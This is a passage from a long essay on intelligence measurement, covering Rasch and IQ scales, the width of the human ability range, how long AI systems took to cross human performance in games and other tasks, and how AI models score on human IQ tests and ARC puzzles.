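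Thurstone found that mental growth was nearly as fast at 14 as at nine, whereas children in Ruf's table gain about 3.8 points a year around nine and 1.5 around 14. The tests and the generations also differ, so we can't attribute the disagreement to scaling alone. But two scales that are both meant to have equal units should agree on whether mental growth in the teens is fast or slow. Wilson (1987), in *A New Method for Representing Mental Growth*, used another unit in a study of twins. He expressed each gain as the number of standard deviations by which scores rose from one age to the next, then added the gains.

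The spread among adults is harder to find than the averages. *Converting IQ* gives figures for one Woodcock-Johnson subtest, on mentally rotating blocks, read off a graph of results from 4,722 people. The average adult scored about 509, and an adult three standard deviations above average scored about 534, so one standard deviation, or 15 IQ points, is about 8 points on the subtest.

One of Ruf's case studies gives a similar figure for the Stanford-Binet. Marissa, aged six and a half, had a full IQ of 131 and performed as well as an average child of nine years and nine months. Ruf's table puts her about 16 points above the average for her age, so 15 IQ points again correspond to about 8 points in the table. One child and one subtest are weak evidence, and the blog's author suspects that the spread on a full test is somewhat wider.

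If the standard deviation among adults is about 8 points, the middle 95 per cent of adults cover about 32 points. That is far more than the 10 points between the average ten-year-old and the average sixteen-year-old, and somewhat less than the 40 points between the ages of five and sixteen. Between one adult in 30 and one in 8 would score below the average ten-year-old. On a question that the average adult gets right half the time, an adult two standard deviations above average would be right about 85 per cent of the time, and an adult two below about 15 per cent.

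Ruf also reports that observed scores range from 376 to 592, though most lie between about 420 and 530. A score of 592 would be about ten standard deviations above the adult average, which nobody would expect in a normal distribution. It probably results from the special rule that publishers need for people near the top of a test, because the Rasch formula gives no finite ability to someone who answers everything correctly.

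These comparisons also assume that the same ability grows throughout childhood. Bayley doubted this in *Consistency and Variability in the Growth of Intelligence* (1949), after following children in Berkeley, California, from birth to 18. Forty of the original 61 stayed for most or all of the study and were tested at up to 38 ages. Their scores before the age of two had little or no relation to their later ones. Bayley then picked the 31 infant tasks that the brightest teenagers had passed earliest relative to the dullest. Even on these tasks, only six of the 12 children had infant scores consistently on the same side of the average as their scores at 17.

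Bayley concluded that intelligence grows as a succession of partly overlapping abilities, and that probably no one would ever devise a test in absolute units that worked from birth to maturity. The Stanford-Binet starts at age two, after the largest of these changes, but its tasks still change a lot. At 435 points, a child repeats a two-word sentence, and at 525, an adult completes a difficult analogy. No one can usefully take both tasks, so the 90-point difference depends on a chain of intermediate tasks and people, much as in Thorndike's scale.

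### Why the scores have no true zero

According to the Mind's Basis post, Rasch scores form a ratio scale with a true zero, like temperatures in kelvins. The average adult, with a score of 510 to 515, would then be 2 or 3 per cent more intelligent than the average ten-year-old and less than 10 per cent more intelligent than the average five-year-old.

This is a mistake, because the 500 for ten-year-olds is a convention, and the publisher could have chosen 100 or 0 instead. The formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding the same number to every person's score and every question's difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged. We therefore cannot determine where zero is from the answers on a test.

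The table below shows the same three average scores in four forms. The last row gives each person's odds of correctly answering a question with a difficulty of 500.

| Form of the score | Age 5 | Age 10 | Age 16 | Age 16 ÷ age 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published CSS | 470 | 500 | 510 | 1.09 |
| CSS minus 400 | 70 | 100 | 110 | 1.57 |
| CSS minus 500 | −30 | 0 | 10 | None |
| Odds of success | 1/27 | 1 | 3 | 81 |

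The odds do have a true zero, which means no chance of success. The post quotes a 1999 letter by Grady Towers, a member of a high-IQ society, who wrote that a mathematical transformation turns Rasch scores into a ratio scale, so that one person can be "twice as intelligent as another". Converting the scores to odds fits his description. On any question that fits the model, a sixteen-year-old has 81 times a five-year-old's odds of success. But this is a ratio of odds, and calling it a ratio of intelligence adds no information and contradicts the post's own figure of less than 10 per cent.

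### Whether the intervals are equal

On a scale without a zero, one could still compare the gaps between scores if the units were equal. But Michell objects that psychologists assume that an ability comes in amounts and seldom test that assumption. In its mathematical form, the objection is that any transformation of the scores that keeps their order can fit the test answers equally well.

Take three people with W scores of 490, 510 and 530. The gap between the slow and the average thinker is 20 points, and so is the gap between the average and the brilliant one. Now write each ability as A = 3^((W − 490) ÷ 10), and convert the difficulty of each question, D, in the same way. The abilities become 1, 9 and 81, and the Rasch formula becomes

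chance of a correct answer = A ÷ (A + D)

This gives the same chance as before for every person and every question, but the upper gap is now 72 and the lower gap is 8. No set of answers could show which version has equal units, because both predict the same answers.

One reply from defenders of the Rasch model is that W points are a good choice because they make comparisons between people independent of the questions. A 10-point lead triples the odds of a correct answer on both easy and hard questions. This is an advantage over raw scores, where a test with more hard questions can widen one gap and narrow another, as with Raven's Matrices. But the transformed version has the same advantage, because Ann's ability is three times Ben's on every question.

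Their stronger reply is that the assumption of quantity can fail a test. If ability and difficulty are quantities, and the chance of success depends only on the difference between them, then the chances must follow certain patterns. Conjoint measurement, a mathematical theory from the 1960s, works out what these are. Suppose that

- Ann does better on a medium question than Ben does on an easy one, and
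- Ben does better on a hard question than Cara does on the medium one.

Ann must then do better on the hard question than Cara does on the easy one. The two facts are a − m > b − e and b − h > c − m, where the letters stand for the three people and the medium, easy and hard questions. Adding them and cancelling b and m gives a − h > c − e. This rule depends only on the order of the chances, so data that break it will still break it however the scale is stretched.

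This means that the claim that intelligence is a quantity has some content. But a good fit is weaker evidence for it if the testers chose the questions to produce that fit. According to Engelhard, Rasch advocated building questions and then selecting the ones that meet the model's requirements. The answers of the pupils in grades seven and eight fitted the model well, and the questions kept their relative difficulties in both grades. In Fox and Mitchum's comparison of generations on Raven's Matrices, however, the relative difficulties changed, because some questions became much easier and others did not.

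Another difficulty is that the Rasch model derives the distances on its scale from people's inconsistency, meaning how often they fail questions below their level or pass questions above it. If people never did either, their answers would reveal only the order of people and questions. If distraction makes a group answer more erratically, the odds of a correct answer move closer to even, and the same difference in ability shows up as fewer points. Young children are probably more erratic than adults, so a gap of 20 points between two four-year-olds might stand for a larger difference in ability than the same gap between two adults. Careful checks of fit can catch some of this, but they cannot determine which group's inconsistency should set the unit.

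Similar arguments predate the Rasch model. *Norman Campbell's Theory of Fundamental Measurement* discusses the criteria that physicists thought all measurement must meet, and names Stevens as their most vigorous opponent. One can lay two rods end to end and check that together they match the length of a third, but nobody can join two minds in this way. Conjoint measurement is the best substitute so far, and it could justify equal intervals only by assuming that ability and difficulty combine by simple subtraction.

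For people of similar age and background who take the same questions, Rasch scores are a sensible approximation to equal units, and clearly better than raw totals. The case for treating them as equal units is much weaker across the whole range from toddlers to gifted adults. It is weakest for the comparison in the second claim, because whether the brilliant are further from the average than the slow are depends on which formula is chosen, and the formulas fit equally well.

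### Tracking change in one person

Rasch scores are most useful for following the same person over time, especially someone with an intellectual disability. Suppose a child scores 440 at age four and 450 shortly after turning six. Her odds of answering any given question correctly have tripled. But the average child has gone from 460 to 480 in the same time, so she has fallen further behind, and her IQ has probably dropped. A doctor who looked only at her IQ might think she was losing abilities.

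IQ scores also have a floor. Many tests don't give scores below 40, so everyone under that level gets the same score, however much their abilities differ or improve.

*Person Ability Scores as an Alternative to Norm-Referenced Scores as Outcome Measures* (Farmer, Kaat and colleagues, 2020) illustrated both problems with two small groups. The researchers measured the everyday skills of 29 people with a rare metabolic disorder twice, six months apart. Many of the scores that compared these people with others of their age fell, while their Rasch scores held steady or rose. The second group, 26 participants with autism or delayed development, took an ability test twice within a year. Their scores relative to their age barely changed, but their Rasch scores rose clearly on every part of the test.

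*Which Score for What?* (Farmer, Thurm, Das and colleagues, 2025) compared seven ways of scoring the Stanford-Binet, including IQ, extended IQ, age equivalents, raw totals and the Rasch ability score, using data from two long-term studies of people with rare genetic conditions. None followed a normal curve convincingly, and floor effects made most of the scores based on age norms unsuitable for studying change. The Rasch ability score was the most valid measure of change in an individual.

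The simulation in *Comparing ability and norm-referenced scores as clinical trial outcomes for neurodevelopmental disabilities* also favored ability scores. They generally gave a trial a better chance of detecting a real effect, and their advantage grew with the severity of the disability. *Improving IQ measurement in intellectual disabilities using true deviation from population norms* proposes a different remedy for the floor, which is to calculate how many standard deviations a person's raw score lies below the average for their age, with no lower limit. This distinguishes between people who receive the same lowest IQ score, but it still measures them against an average that changes with age.

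For all of this, a researcher only needs a score that goes up when the person can do more, in steps that are roughly comparable over that person's range. The scale doesn't need a true zero, or a unit that means the same for toddlers and professors. Farmer and Kaat's team warn that even then, a gain of a given number of points has no obvious practical meaning until someone has studied what it changes in a person's life. They also warn that each ability score applies only to one part of one version of a test, so researchers cannot compare a person's scores on old and new versions.

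## How wide the human range is and how long machines took to cross it

Some forecasts about AI depend on the width of the human range, the distance between low and high human performance. The wider the range, the longer a machine improving at a steady pace will take to cross it. If the range is narrow, the first AI system that thinks better than Einstein might come very soon after the first one that thinks as well as a slow adult. Nobody has a proven unit of intelligence for measuring the range, so both sides of the dispute over its width rely on indirect evidence.

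### Yudkowsky's line and Grace's reply

The best-known picture of a narrow human range comes from *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk. He wrote that in everyday life, intelligence seems to run from the "village idiot" at the bottom to Einstein at the top. He drew a longer scale that starts with a mouse and a chimpanzee, puts the village idiot and Einstein close together a little further on, and continues far beyond Einstein.

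He bases his argument on how brains are built. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and any genetic differences between them are small adjustments to the same basic design. A chimpanzee's brain differs much more from both. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram in 2006, he objected that Einstein belonged far off to the right.

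The essay does not discuss how fast AI will improve, but others have drawn conclusions about that from it. Scott Alexander set out the reasoning in a 2017 post on his blog, Slate Star Codex. Measured by neurons, brain structure or the amount of evolution required, the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee is immense and the gap between an average person and Einstein is trivial. If AI has to cover the same distances, it could take ten years to get from mouse to chimpanzee, then reach the average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein on 2 January.

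Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the history and future of AI progress, came to a different view. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* argues as follows:

1. On most tasks, some people do about as badly as possible, and others are spread out all the way from there to the best.
2. On many tasks, the best people do many times better than mediocre ones.
3. Machines have usually taken decades to get from low to high human performance.
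4. The human range is therefore wide compared with what lies below it, at least on the tasks people care about.

Yudkowsky compares brains while Grace compares performance, and similar brains can perform very differently. AI Impacts gives the extreme case of a brain-dead person, whose brain often has much the same architecture as a healthy one. Nobody would infer that a machine performing at the brain-dead person's level is only a small step from performing at a healthy person's level. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of the essay also objected that the line separates humans and apes too neatly, because a person with a profound intellectual disability may be less capable than an average chimpanzee.

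These are good objections to using Yudkowsky's line to predict performance. But Grace also needs a measure of performance to show that the range is wide, and different measures give very different widths.

### Ratios between the best and the worst

David Wechsler, the psychologist who later established the deviation IQ, tried to measure how wide the human range is in *The Range of Human Capacities* (1935). According to William Stephenson's review of the book, Wechsler collected about ninety sets of measurements, on groups of between 200 and nearly 100,000 people. For each set, he divided the figure for the second-highest person in every thousand by the figure for the second-lowest.

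| Measure | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|
| Body temperature | 1.04 |
| Height | 1.28 |
| Pulse rate | 1.86 |
| High jump | 2.02 |
| IQ | 2.30 |
| Body weight | 2.44 |
| Sorting cards | 2.50 |
| Learning, in a substitution test | 3.81 |

The ratios for mental abilities are mostly between two and four. Wechsler concluded that people differ much less than we tend to think.

The ratios for IQ and body temperature should not be in the table, because neither scale has a true zero. Card-sorting speed and vocabulary size are better cases because they do have one, and the ratio of 1.9 between large and small vocabularies fits Wechsler's pattern. But even a measure with a true zero can give almost any ratio if the tester can choose the task. Stephenson described an intelligence test for applicants to University College London on which the second-lowest and second-highest in a thousand scored 50 and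 400, a ratio of eight. He pointed out that a longer test with more questions would raise the ratio further, because the weakest applicants seldom finished a question in the time allowed.

Measures of achievement give much larger ratios. The physicist William Shockley counted scientific publications in *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957) and found that some researchers published at least fifty times as much as others. His explanation, as summarised in the Stanford Exploration Project's *How to publish*, is that publishing a paper takes several steps, such as finding a good problem, recognising a worthwhile result and writing it up. A researcher's output is the product of his abilities at all of them:

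output = F₁ × F₂ × F₃ × …

A researcher who is 50 per cent better than a colleague at each of the eight steps in the summary produces 1.5⁸, or about 25, times as much. An advantage of only 63 per cent at each step leads to a fiftyfold difference.

Wechsler's small ratios and Shockley's large ones can therefore both be right. Wechsler believed that geniuses have only slightly more capacity than other very able people, and that this small advantage makes a vast difference to what they produce. Under Shockley's formula, a machine that becomes 63 per cent better at every step crosses the whole fiftyfold range of output, which makes a fast crossing more likely. But a machine that cannot do one of the steps produces nothing, however good it is at the rest.

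Output is an imperfect measure of intelligence, though, because researchers also differ in money, assistants, working hours and luck. AI Impacts concedes that it is unclear how much of the large differences in performance comes from general ability and how much from learning or non-intellectual qualities. It also mentions a round of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for North American undergraduates, in which one person scored 100 and a third of the contestants scored zero. The ratio of those scores is undefined, even though the contestants who scored zero obviously had some mathematical ability.

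### What chess ratings imply

Chess has one of the best measures of human performance, because players meet one another under fixed rules and the results go back many decades. The Elo rating system turns those results into numbers. If a win counts as one point and a draw as half a point, the formula for player A's expected score against player B is

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

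The Elo formula is the Rasch formula with an opponent in place of a question. A lead of 400 points gives odds of 10 to 1, and each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. AI Impacts puts beginners at about 800 and world champions at about 2800. The gap of 2,000 points is five steps of 400, so the champion's odds against a beginner are 10⁵, or 100,000 to 1.

The table applies the formula to a beginner, an average player with a rating of 1500, and a champion.

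| Measure | Beginner | Average player | Champion | Champion ÷ beginner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 800 | 1500 | 2800 | 3.5 |
| Expected score against a beginner | 50% | 98.3% | 99.999% | 2 |
| Expected score against an average player | 1.7% | 50% | 99.9% | 57 |
| Expected score against a champion | 0.001% | 0.06% | 50% | 50,000 |
| Odds against any one opponent, with the beginner's set to 1 | 1 | 56 | 100,000 | 100,000 |

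All five rows describe the same three players. Against beginners, the champion scores only twice as many points as another beginner, and the average player does nearly as well as the champion. Someone who saw only those games would place the average player and the champion at almost the same point on a scale, as Yudkowsky did with his two people. Against champions, the beginner and the average player both lose nearly every game, and the champion is far ahead of both.

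The ratio of 3.5 between the ratings is meaningless, because Elo ratings have no true zero either. The figure of 100,000 is a ratio of odds, not skill, and it is an extrapolation. Checking it directly would take hundreds of thousands of games between a champion and a beginner, so it depends instead on a series of intermediate players, much like Thorndike's ladder of tasks.

The gaps between ratings support Grace's view, since the average player is 700 points above the beginner and 1,300 below the champion. But this comparison assumes that a rating point represents the same amount of skill everywhere on the scale. Game results cannot establish that, just as test answers cannot establish it for Rasch scores.

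### How long machines took

Crossing times avoid some of these problems. We can count the years between the first program that played like a beginner and the first that played like a champion, instead of the units that separate the two levels of play.

AI Impacts first estimated that chess programs took roughly forty years to rise from a rating of 1300 to 2800, and that Go programs took around 25 years to cover most of the human range. It later published separate studies with more exact dates.

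| Task | About beginner level | About the best human level | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | 49 |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | More than 30 |
| Draughts | About 1956 | 1994 | About 38 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 (strong professional) | About 20 |
| Detecting diabetic eye disease | 1996 (just below expert) | 2016 | 20 |
| Naming objects in photographs | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) uses 1957 as the start date, based on an unsourced diagram that puts a machine from that year at a rating of about 800. The end date is the year the program Rybka reached 2902, above the highest rating any person had achieved by 2020. IBM's Deep Blue had already beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but winning one match does not prove a higher rating. If 1997 is the end date, the crossing took 40 years.

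Go programs improved slowly for decades, then quickly overtook the best human players. Alexander notes that in 1997 the best program won a prize for beating an 11-year-old who had given it a head start of 11 stones. As late as September 2015, no program had beaten a professional in a fair game. In March 2016 AlphaGo, from Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, dates the end of the crossing to 2017, when AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie. Programs had been better than beginners since at least 1987, so the human range is wider than the six months from September 2015 to March 2016 would suggest on their own.

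The dates for draughts are rougher. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* starts its count in 1956, when the computer scientist Arthur Samuel showed a program on television, though nobody knows exactly how well it played. In 1994 the program Chinook drew six games with the champion, Marion Tinsley. He then withdrew because he was ill, so Chinook took the title without ever beating him.

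In the strategy game StarCraft, machines may not have fully crossed the human range. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, dates the end of the crossing to December 2018, when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a professional who had apparently come 13th in that year's championship series. But in an earlier article, *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (2019), Korzekwa largely agreed with critics who thought AlphaStar won because it could give commands faster and more accurately than any person. A win for that reason would not show that AlphaStar had reached human level at strategy.

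The medical case covers only a small part of the human range. Aysja Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* compares programs with eye specialists, who on average detected 82 per cent of diseased eyes and cleared 95 per cent of healthy ones. A program from 1996 was already close to expert level, at 88 and 84 per cent, and a Google program reached 98 and 93 per cent in 2016. Johnson describes the interval as about ten years, but the dates are twenty years apart. Other programs did not all do as well. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* cites a test of seven programs on 311,604 images, in which most did no better than human graders.

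Machines crossed the human range quickly in recognising what photographs show. In the ImageNet contest, a program had five guesses at what each picture showed. For *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), AI Impacts asked five people to try the task, and their median score was 81 per cent. The better of two people who had studied the categories scored about 95 per cent. The best program scored 72 per cent in 2010, 85 per cent in 2012 and slightly more than 95 per cent in 2015.

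However, a model that does better than people on one set of photographs may not see better than they do in general. AIhub's *Image recognition accuracy* (2024) reports that people still outperformed object recognition models in real applications, although the models did well on the standard datasets.

Competition mathematics is a more recent case, and the comparison with people has become fairer. In July 2024, two DeepMind programs scored 28 out of 42 on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, one point short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into a formal language, and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours. In July 2025, another DeepMind program worked from the problems in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit and scored 35, enough for gold, though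 five students had perfect scores. Programs went from silver to gold in a year, but almost everyone who competes is already exceptionally good at mathematics, so this covers only the upper end of the human range.

### Whether past crossings predict future ones

Most of the slow crossings are games, as AI Impacts acknowledges. Researchers also tend to record the later part of a crossing better than the beginning. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a project to collect more crossing times, found that testers often compare machines only with experts, which leaves no date for when the machines passed beginners or average people.

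Readers of Alexander's post raised the more basic problem that people hold contests between humans and machines only when both have a chance. Nobody holds a contest in adding up spreadsheets, because the computer would always win. Another reader replied that this explains why people and machines often perform similarly on the tasks we compare, but not why machines then take so long to cross the human range.

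The reply is right about crossings that have already begun, but the choice of tasks can still bias the sample. Suppose machines cross the human range in one year on half of all tasks and in 40 years on the other half, and the crossings start at random times. At any moment, 40 of every 41 tasks on which machines are within the human range will be slow ones. Researchers who pick tasks where people and machines are currently close will therefore find mostly slow crossings, even though half of all crossings are fast.

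How long machines take to cross the human range also depends on how fast the field progresses. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* gives the best chess program of 1984 a rating of 1631. Combined with AI Impacts' figures, this rating implies that programs gained about 31 points a year from 1957 to 1984 and about 58 a year from 1984 to 2006. At the later pace, the crossing would have taken 36 years instead of 49. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* attributes 30 to 50 per cent of recent gains in chess ratings to faster computers and the rest to better programs. A field with more money, computers and researchers could cross the same distance much sooner.

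One way around this is to compare the time machines spent within the human range with the time they spent below it. AI Impacts suggests that this comparison should stay informative even if AI starts to improve in a new way, for example by redesigning itself. The first complete chess program played at about beginner level, so chess programs spent roughly no time below the human range and 49 years within it. Image-recognition programs spent more than 14 years below the level of untrained people and three years within the human range.

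These opposite results probably reflect differences in people's prior practice more than differences between the machines. The human range in chess runs from adults who have just learned the rules to players with a lifetime of practice. The range in ImageNet starts with people who are new to the test but have been recognising dogs and cups since infancy. If this explanation is right, the 49 years machines took to cross the range in chess are a poor measure of the distance between a slow thinker and a brilliant one with the same training.

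### Why people differ so much

Grace uses harmful mutations to explain how people with such similar brains can perform so differently. New ones arise in every generation, and natural selection removes them only gradually, so people carry different numbers of them. If many of these mutations affect thinking, people will differ in ability.

This would happen whether better brains are easy or hard to design. Removing a random part usually makes a machine worse, but that does not mean the machine was easy to build or that adding a random part would improve it. AI Impacts therefore concludes that differences between people are weak evidence about how hard it is to make a human-level AI smarter. This weakens both the argument that the step from average to Einstein is easy for engineers because human brains are similar, and the argument that it is hard because people's performance differs so much.

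Alexander finds this plausible but incomplete, because it doesn't explain why the human range should look wide compared with the gap between a mouse and an average person. He considers three other explanations.

One possible explanation for the wide human range is that people use only a small part of their brains' power on tasks like chess. Alexander compares the brain to a powerful gaming computer that a child's parents have locked so that it runs only Minecraft, a game about building with blocks. The child can build a calculator out of the blocks, but it will be very slow. In the same way, a brain that evolved for moving around and recognising things may have to play chess by an indirect, inefficient method, and a few people may find a better one. This would explain why people who catch a ball with ease struggle to multiply two-digit numbers in their heads. Alexander objected that the human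 range also looked wide in driving, which relies on seeing and moving, because self-driving cars in 2017 seemed to him to be stuck between the worst human drivers and the best. But driving also takes practice and attention, so his example does not rule the explanation out.

Another explanation is that machines are far above people in some parts of a task and far below them in others. A self-driving car has quick reflexes and never gets lost, but it may not know what to do about ice or an animal on the road. Its average can stay within the human range for years, even though few of its separate abilities are at a human level. Alexander thought it strange that the average lands in the human range so often, but his readers' point about which contests people hold explains much of that.

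His last explanation is that the human range is immense. He imagines a "Zoological IQ" on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. If a project took five years to get from 0 to 20 and continued at the same pace, it would need another 45 years to reach Einstein. More than 37 of those years would fall between the village idiot and Einstein.

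Alexander invented these numbers, and with the real measurements he offers, the result again depends on how the gaps are compared. The encephalization quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with the size expected for its body, is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The gap between mice and chimpanzees is larger as a ratio (five times compared with three), but the gap between chimpanzees and humans is larger by subtraction (5 compared with 2). Alexander also cites a sample of 46 men whose brains ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres. That spread is nearly as large as the difference between the smallest of those brains and a large chimpanzee brain of 500. But brain size is a crude guide to ability, and he expects most harmful mutations to make brains less efficient without making them smaller.

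AI could still progress quickly even if the human range is wide. Alexander reasons that if evolution crossed an enormous distance from apes to humans in a short time, then intelligence may be easy to increase once the basic design works. He compares it to the hydrogen bomb, which is very hard to invent but easy to make bigger by adding more hydrogen. But he admits that nothing like this had happened in chess or driving, where each improvement took a lot of work.

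## Machines taking tests designed for people

Chess and Go each measure one skill, and a machine can cross the human range in either without getting better at anything else. Psychologists, however, use a person's score on an intelligence test, which may contain only a few dozen puzzles, to predict how well that person will do at many other things. The third of the four claims is that machines vary along the same dimension as people and in the same unit. If that is true, a machine's score should support the same predictions.

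### IQ scores for AI systems

Many of the IQ figures in news stories about AI come from TrackingAI, a website where Maxim Lott publishes chatbots' scores on an online test from Mensa Norway, the Norwegian branch of a society for people with high IQs. The test has 35 puzzles with abstract figures, much like Raven's Matrices. In 2024, OpenAI's o1 model solved 25 of them, according to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI’s Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test*. CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test* reports that o1's successor, o3, scored an IQ of 136 in April 2025 and that GPT-5.4 Pro reached 150 in April 2026.

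The Norwegian puzzles are online, and AI companies train their models on material from the internet, so a model may have seen the answers. Lott therefore wrote a second set of puzzles and kept it offline. o3 scored 136 on the Norwegian test and 116 on the offline set, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test*. About one person in 120 scores at least 136, and about one in seven scores at least 116. A later model, Grok-4 in its "Expert Mode", had a smaller gap, with 136 on the Norwegian test and 126 offline, according to the website Aigazine.

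Memorised answers could explain these gaps, but so could harder puzzles in the offline set. The two tests may also base their average of 100 on different groups of people.

Scores also depend on whether the model receives the puzzles as words or as pictures. In June 2025, TrackingAI listed o3 at 133 with words and 86 with pictures. A written description completes part of the task, because whoever writes "a square with dark slanted lines" has already decided which features matter. FAIRAVEN, the program that solved Raven's items in 1990, also worked from descriptions. The gap had nearly closed by April 2026, when Pulse's *The Smartest AI Models of 2026* (2026) put GPT-5.4 Pro at 145 with pictures.

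A score of 150 on Mensa Norway's online test would be hard to interpret even for a person. Mensa Norway's *IQ testing* says the test is for practice and is not authorised. TrendingUS, a web guide of uncertain reliability, gives the test's range as 85 to 145. If that is right, nobody can score 150 on it. Also, only about four in 10,000 people reach that level, so finding out how they perform takes a huge sample.

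### Why human norms do not carry over

The formula for the deviation IQ adds 15 points to 100 for each standard deviation above the human average. It can be applied to any raw score, whether or not a person earned it. Suppose people solve 17 of the 35 puzzles on average, with a standard deviation of 6. The formula then gives an IQ of 120 to a person or a chatbot that solves 25, and an IQ of 145 to a sheet of paper with all 35 correct answers printed on it.

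The number is informative about people because of how psychologists build the tests. They keep puzzles on which performance correlates with other abilities, so someone who solves many of them probably also has a good vocabulary and calculates well. The correlations also allow a rough estimate of how far above average that person will be in those abilities. In the adult sample that Canivez and Watkins analysed, matrix puzzles had a loading of 0.66 on the general factor and vocabulary had a loading of 0.70. Someone who scores 150 on matrices is 3.33 standard deviations above average on that test. Their expected position on the general factor is 3.33 × 0.66 = 2.2 standard deviations above average, which is an IQ of 133. Their expected vocabulary score is 123 if the two tests are related only through the general factor.

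None of this follows for the sheet of paper or for a chatbot, because the loadings come from correlations between people. The formula would have given FAIRAVEN an IQ well above 100, although FAIRAVEN could solve only matrix problems. Researchers comparing generations test for measurement invariance, which nobody has shown between people and machines.

Unlike FAIRAVEN, current chatbots can also translate, write programs and answer questions about law. We know this because people have tested them on those tasks. A score of 150 on the matrices alone would not show whether GPT-5.4 Pro could write a letter.

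Inferring a wider ability from a test score has failed before. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) describes early studies in which language models, the programs behind chatbots, did nearly as well as people on tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else knows or wants. Children who pass such a test can usually use the ability in everyday life too, but follow-up work found the models' ability brittle and suggested that they relied on shallow shortcuts.

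### Scoring models on human ability categories

Testing a wider range of abilities might avoid the problem of relying on one kind of puzzle. Reddy (2025), in *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation*, tested language models on four of the broad abilities derived from Carroll's hierarchy: fluid reasoning, crystallized knowledge, quantitative reasoning, and reading and writing. He scored the answers in two ways. The strict method accepted only an exact match with the expected answer, such as "Paris". In the lenient method, another language model judged whether the answer contained the right idea.

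Here are his results for two of the models, Claude Opus 4.1 from the company Anthropic and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| | Claude, lenient | Claude, strict | Gemini, lenient | Gemini, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning | 78% | 58% | 67% | 40% |
| Crystallized knowledge | 56% | 100% | 36% | 100% |
| Quantitative reasoning | 98% | 30% | 80% | 24% |
| Reading and writing | 84% | 20% | 66% | 16% |

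Reddy concludes that human ability categories cannot apply to language models at all. He compares applying them to measuring a river's athleticism by its speed. His evidence is mainly that the two methods disagreed, correlating at only 0.175 over 1,800 scored answers. He relies most on the results for crystallized intelligence, where every model had a perfect strict score and a much lower lenient one.

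A scoring error is a more likely explanation for that row. An answer that matches the expected one exactly must also contain the right idea, so the strict score should never be higher than the score for having the right idea. In Reddy's own example, a model fails the strict test because it replies in a full sentence that the capital of France is Paris. His abstract gives strict scores close to zero on crystallized tasks, then 100 per cent in the next sentence. He calculates that eight models had a chance of about 1 in 10¹²⁰ of all getting perfect scores, but this assumes that each answer had a 50 per cent chance of being right.

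Reddy announces nine models, but he lists one of them twice and gives results for only eight. The judge's instructions, as printed, give one point for a correct answer and one for an incorrect answer, presumably a misprint for zero. He doesn't report the human averages and standard deviations behind his IQ figures, and the IQ figures are hard to reconcile with the table. Gemini got an IQ of 121.4 and Claude got 115, although Claude did at least as well as Gemini in every row by both methods.

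Still, the preprint illustrates how much an AI system's IQ can depend on how the test is scored. The usual formula put Gemini 2.5 Flash in the top 8 per cent of people. A second formula, from the family of models that includes Rasch's, gave it an IQ of 80.7, which is in the bottom 10 per cent. Strict scoring also penalised AI systems for the wordy style their makers had trained into them, whereas a human examiner who asked a child for the capital of France would not take off marks for an answer in a full sentence.

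These faults count against one study, and the categories might still be useful with better scoring. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues, 2026) compares the cognitive profiles of successive models with human norms and describes their development as uneven. An uneven profile makes it hard to give a model a single score, because the score depends on how much weight each ability gets, as with the 60-year-old who knows more words than a 20-year-old but reasons less well.

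### Puzzles meant to be new

If a model's training may have included the test, its score could reflect practice more than ability. The AI researcher François Chollet made this problem central to *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which treats intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. He designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) to measure intelligence in this sense. Each task has a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by filling every closed shape with red. The solver then gets another first grid and has to produce the second without a list of options, so guessing hardly helps.

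ARC Prize, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded in 2024, runs the tests. It keeps some tasks unpublished and requires AI companies not to retain them, though it acknowledges in its testing policy that some may leak over time. People find most of the tasks fairly easy. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97 and 98 per cent on the private tasks of the original version and together solved every task. For the harder second version, ARC-AGI-2, the organisers gave each task to between two and ten members of the public and kept only the tasks that at least two of them solved.

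As a group, people can solve every task in ARC-AGI-2, but the test-takers' average score was about 60 per cent. For example, if six out of ten people solve each task, and a different six each time, the group solves everything and the average score is 60 per cent.

Models passed this average in less than a year. In December 2025 the best verified commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6 per cent, according to ARC Prize (2025). In November 2026 ARC Prize's running table of scores, *Results*, listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8 per cent and several other models above 90. If ARC-AGI-2 measures reasoning about unfamiliar figures, these models are now much better at it than most people.

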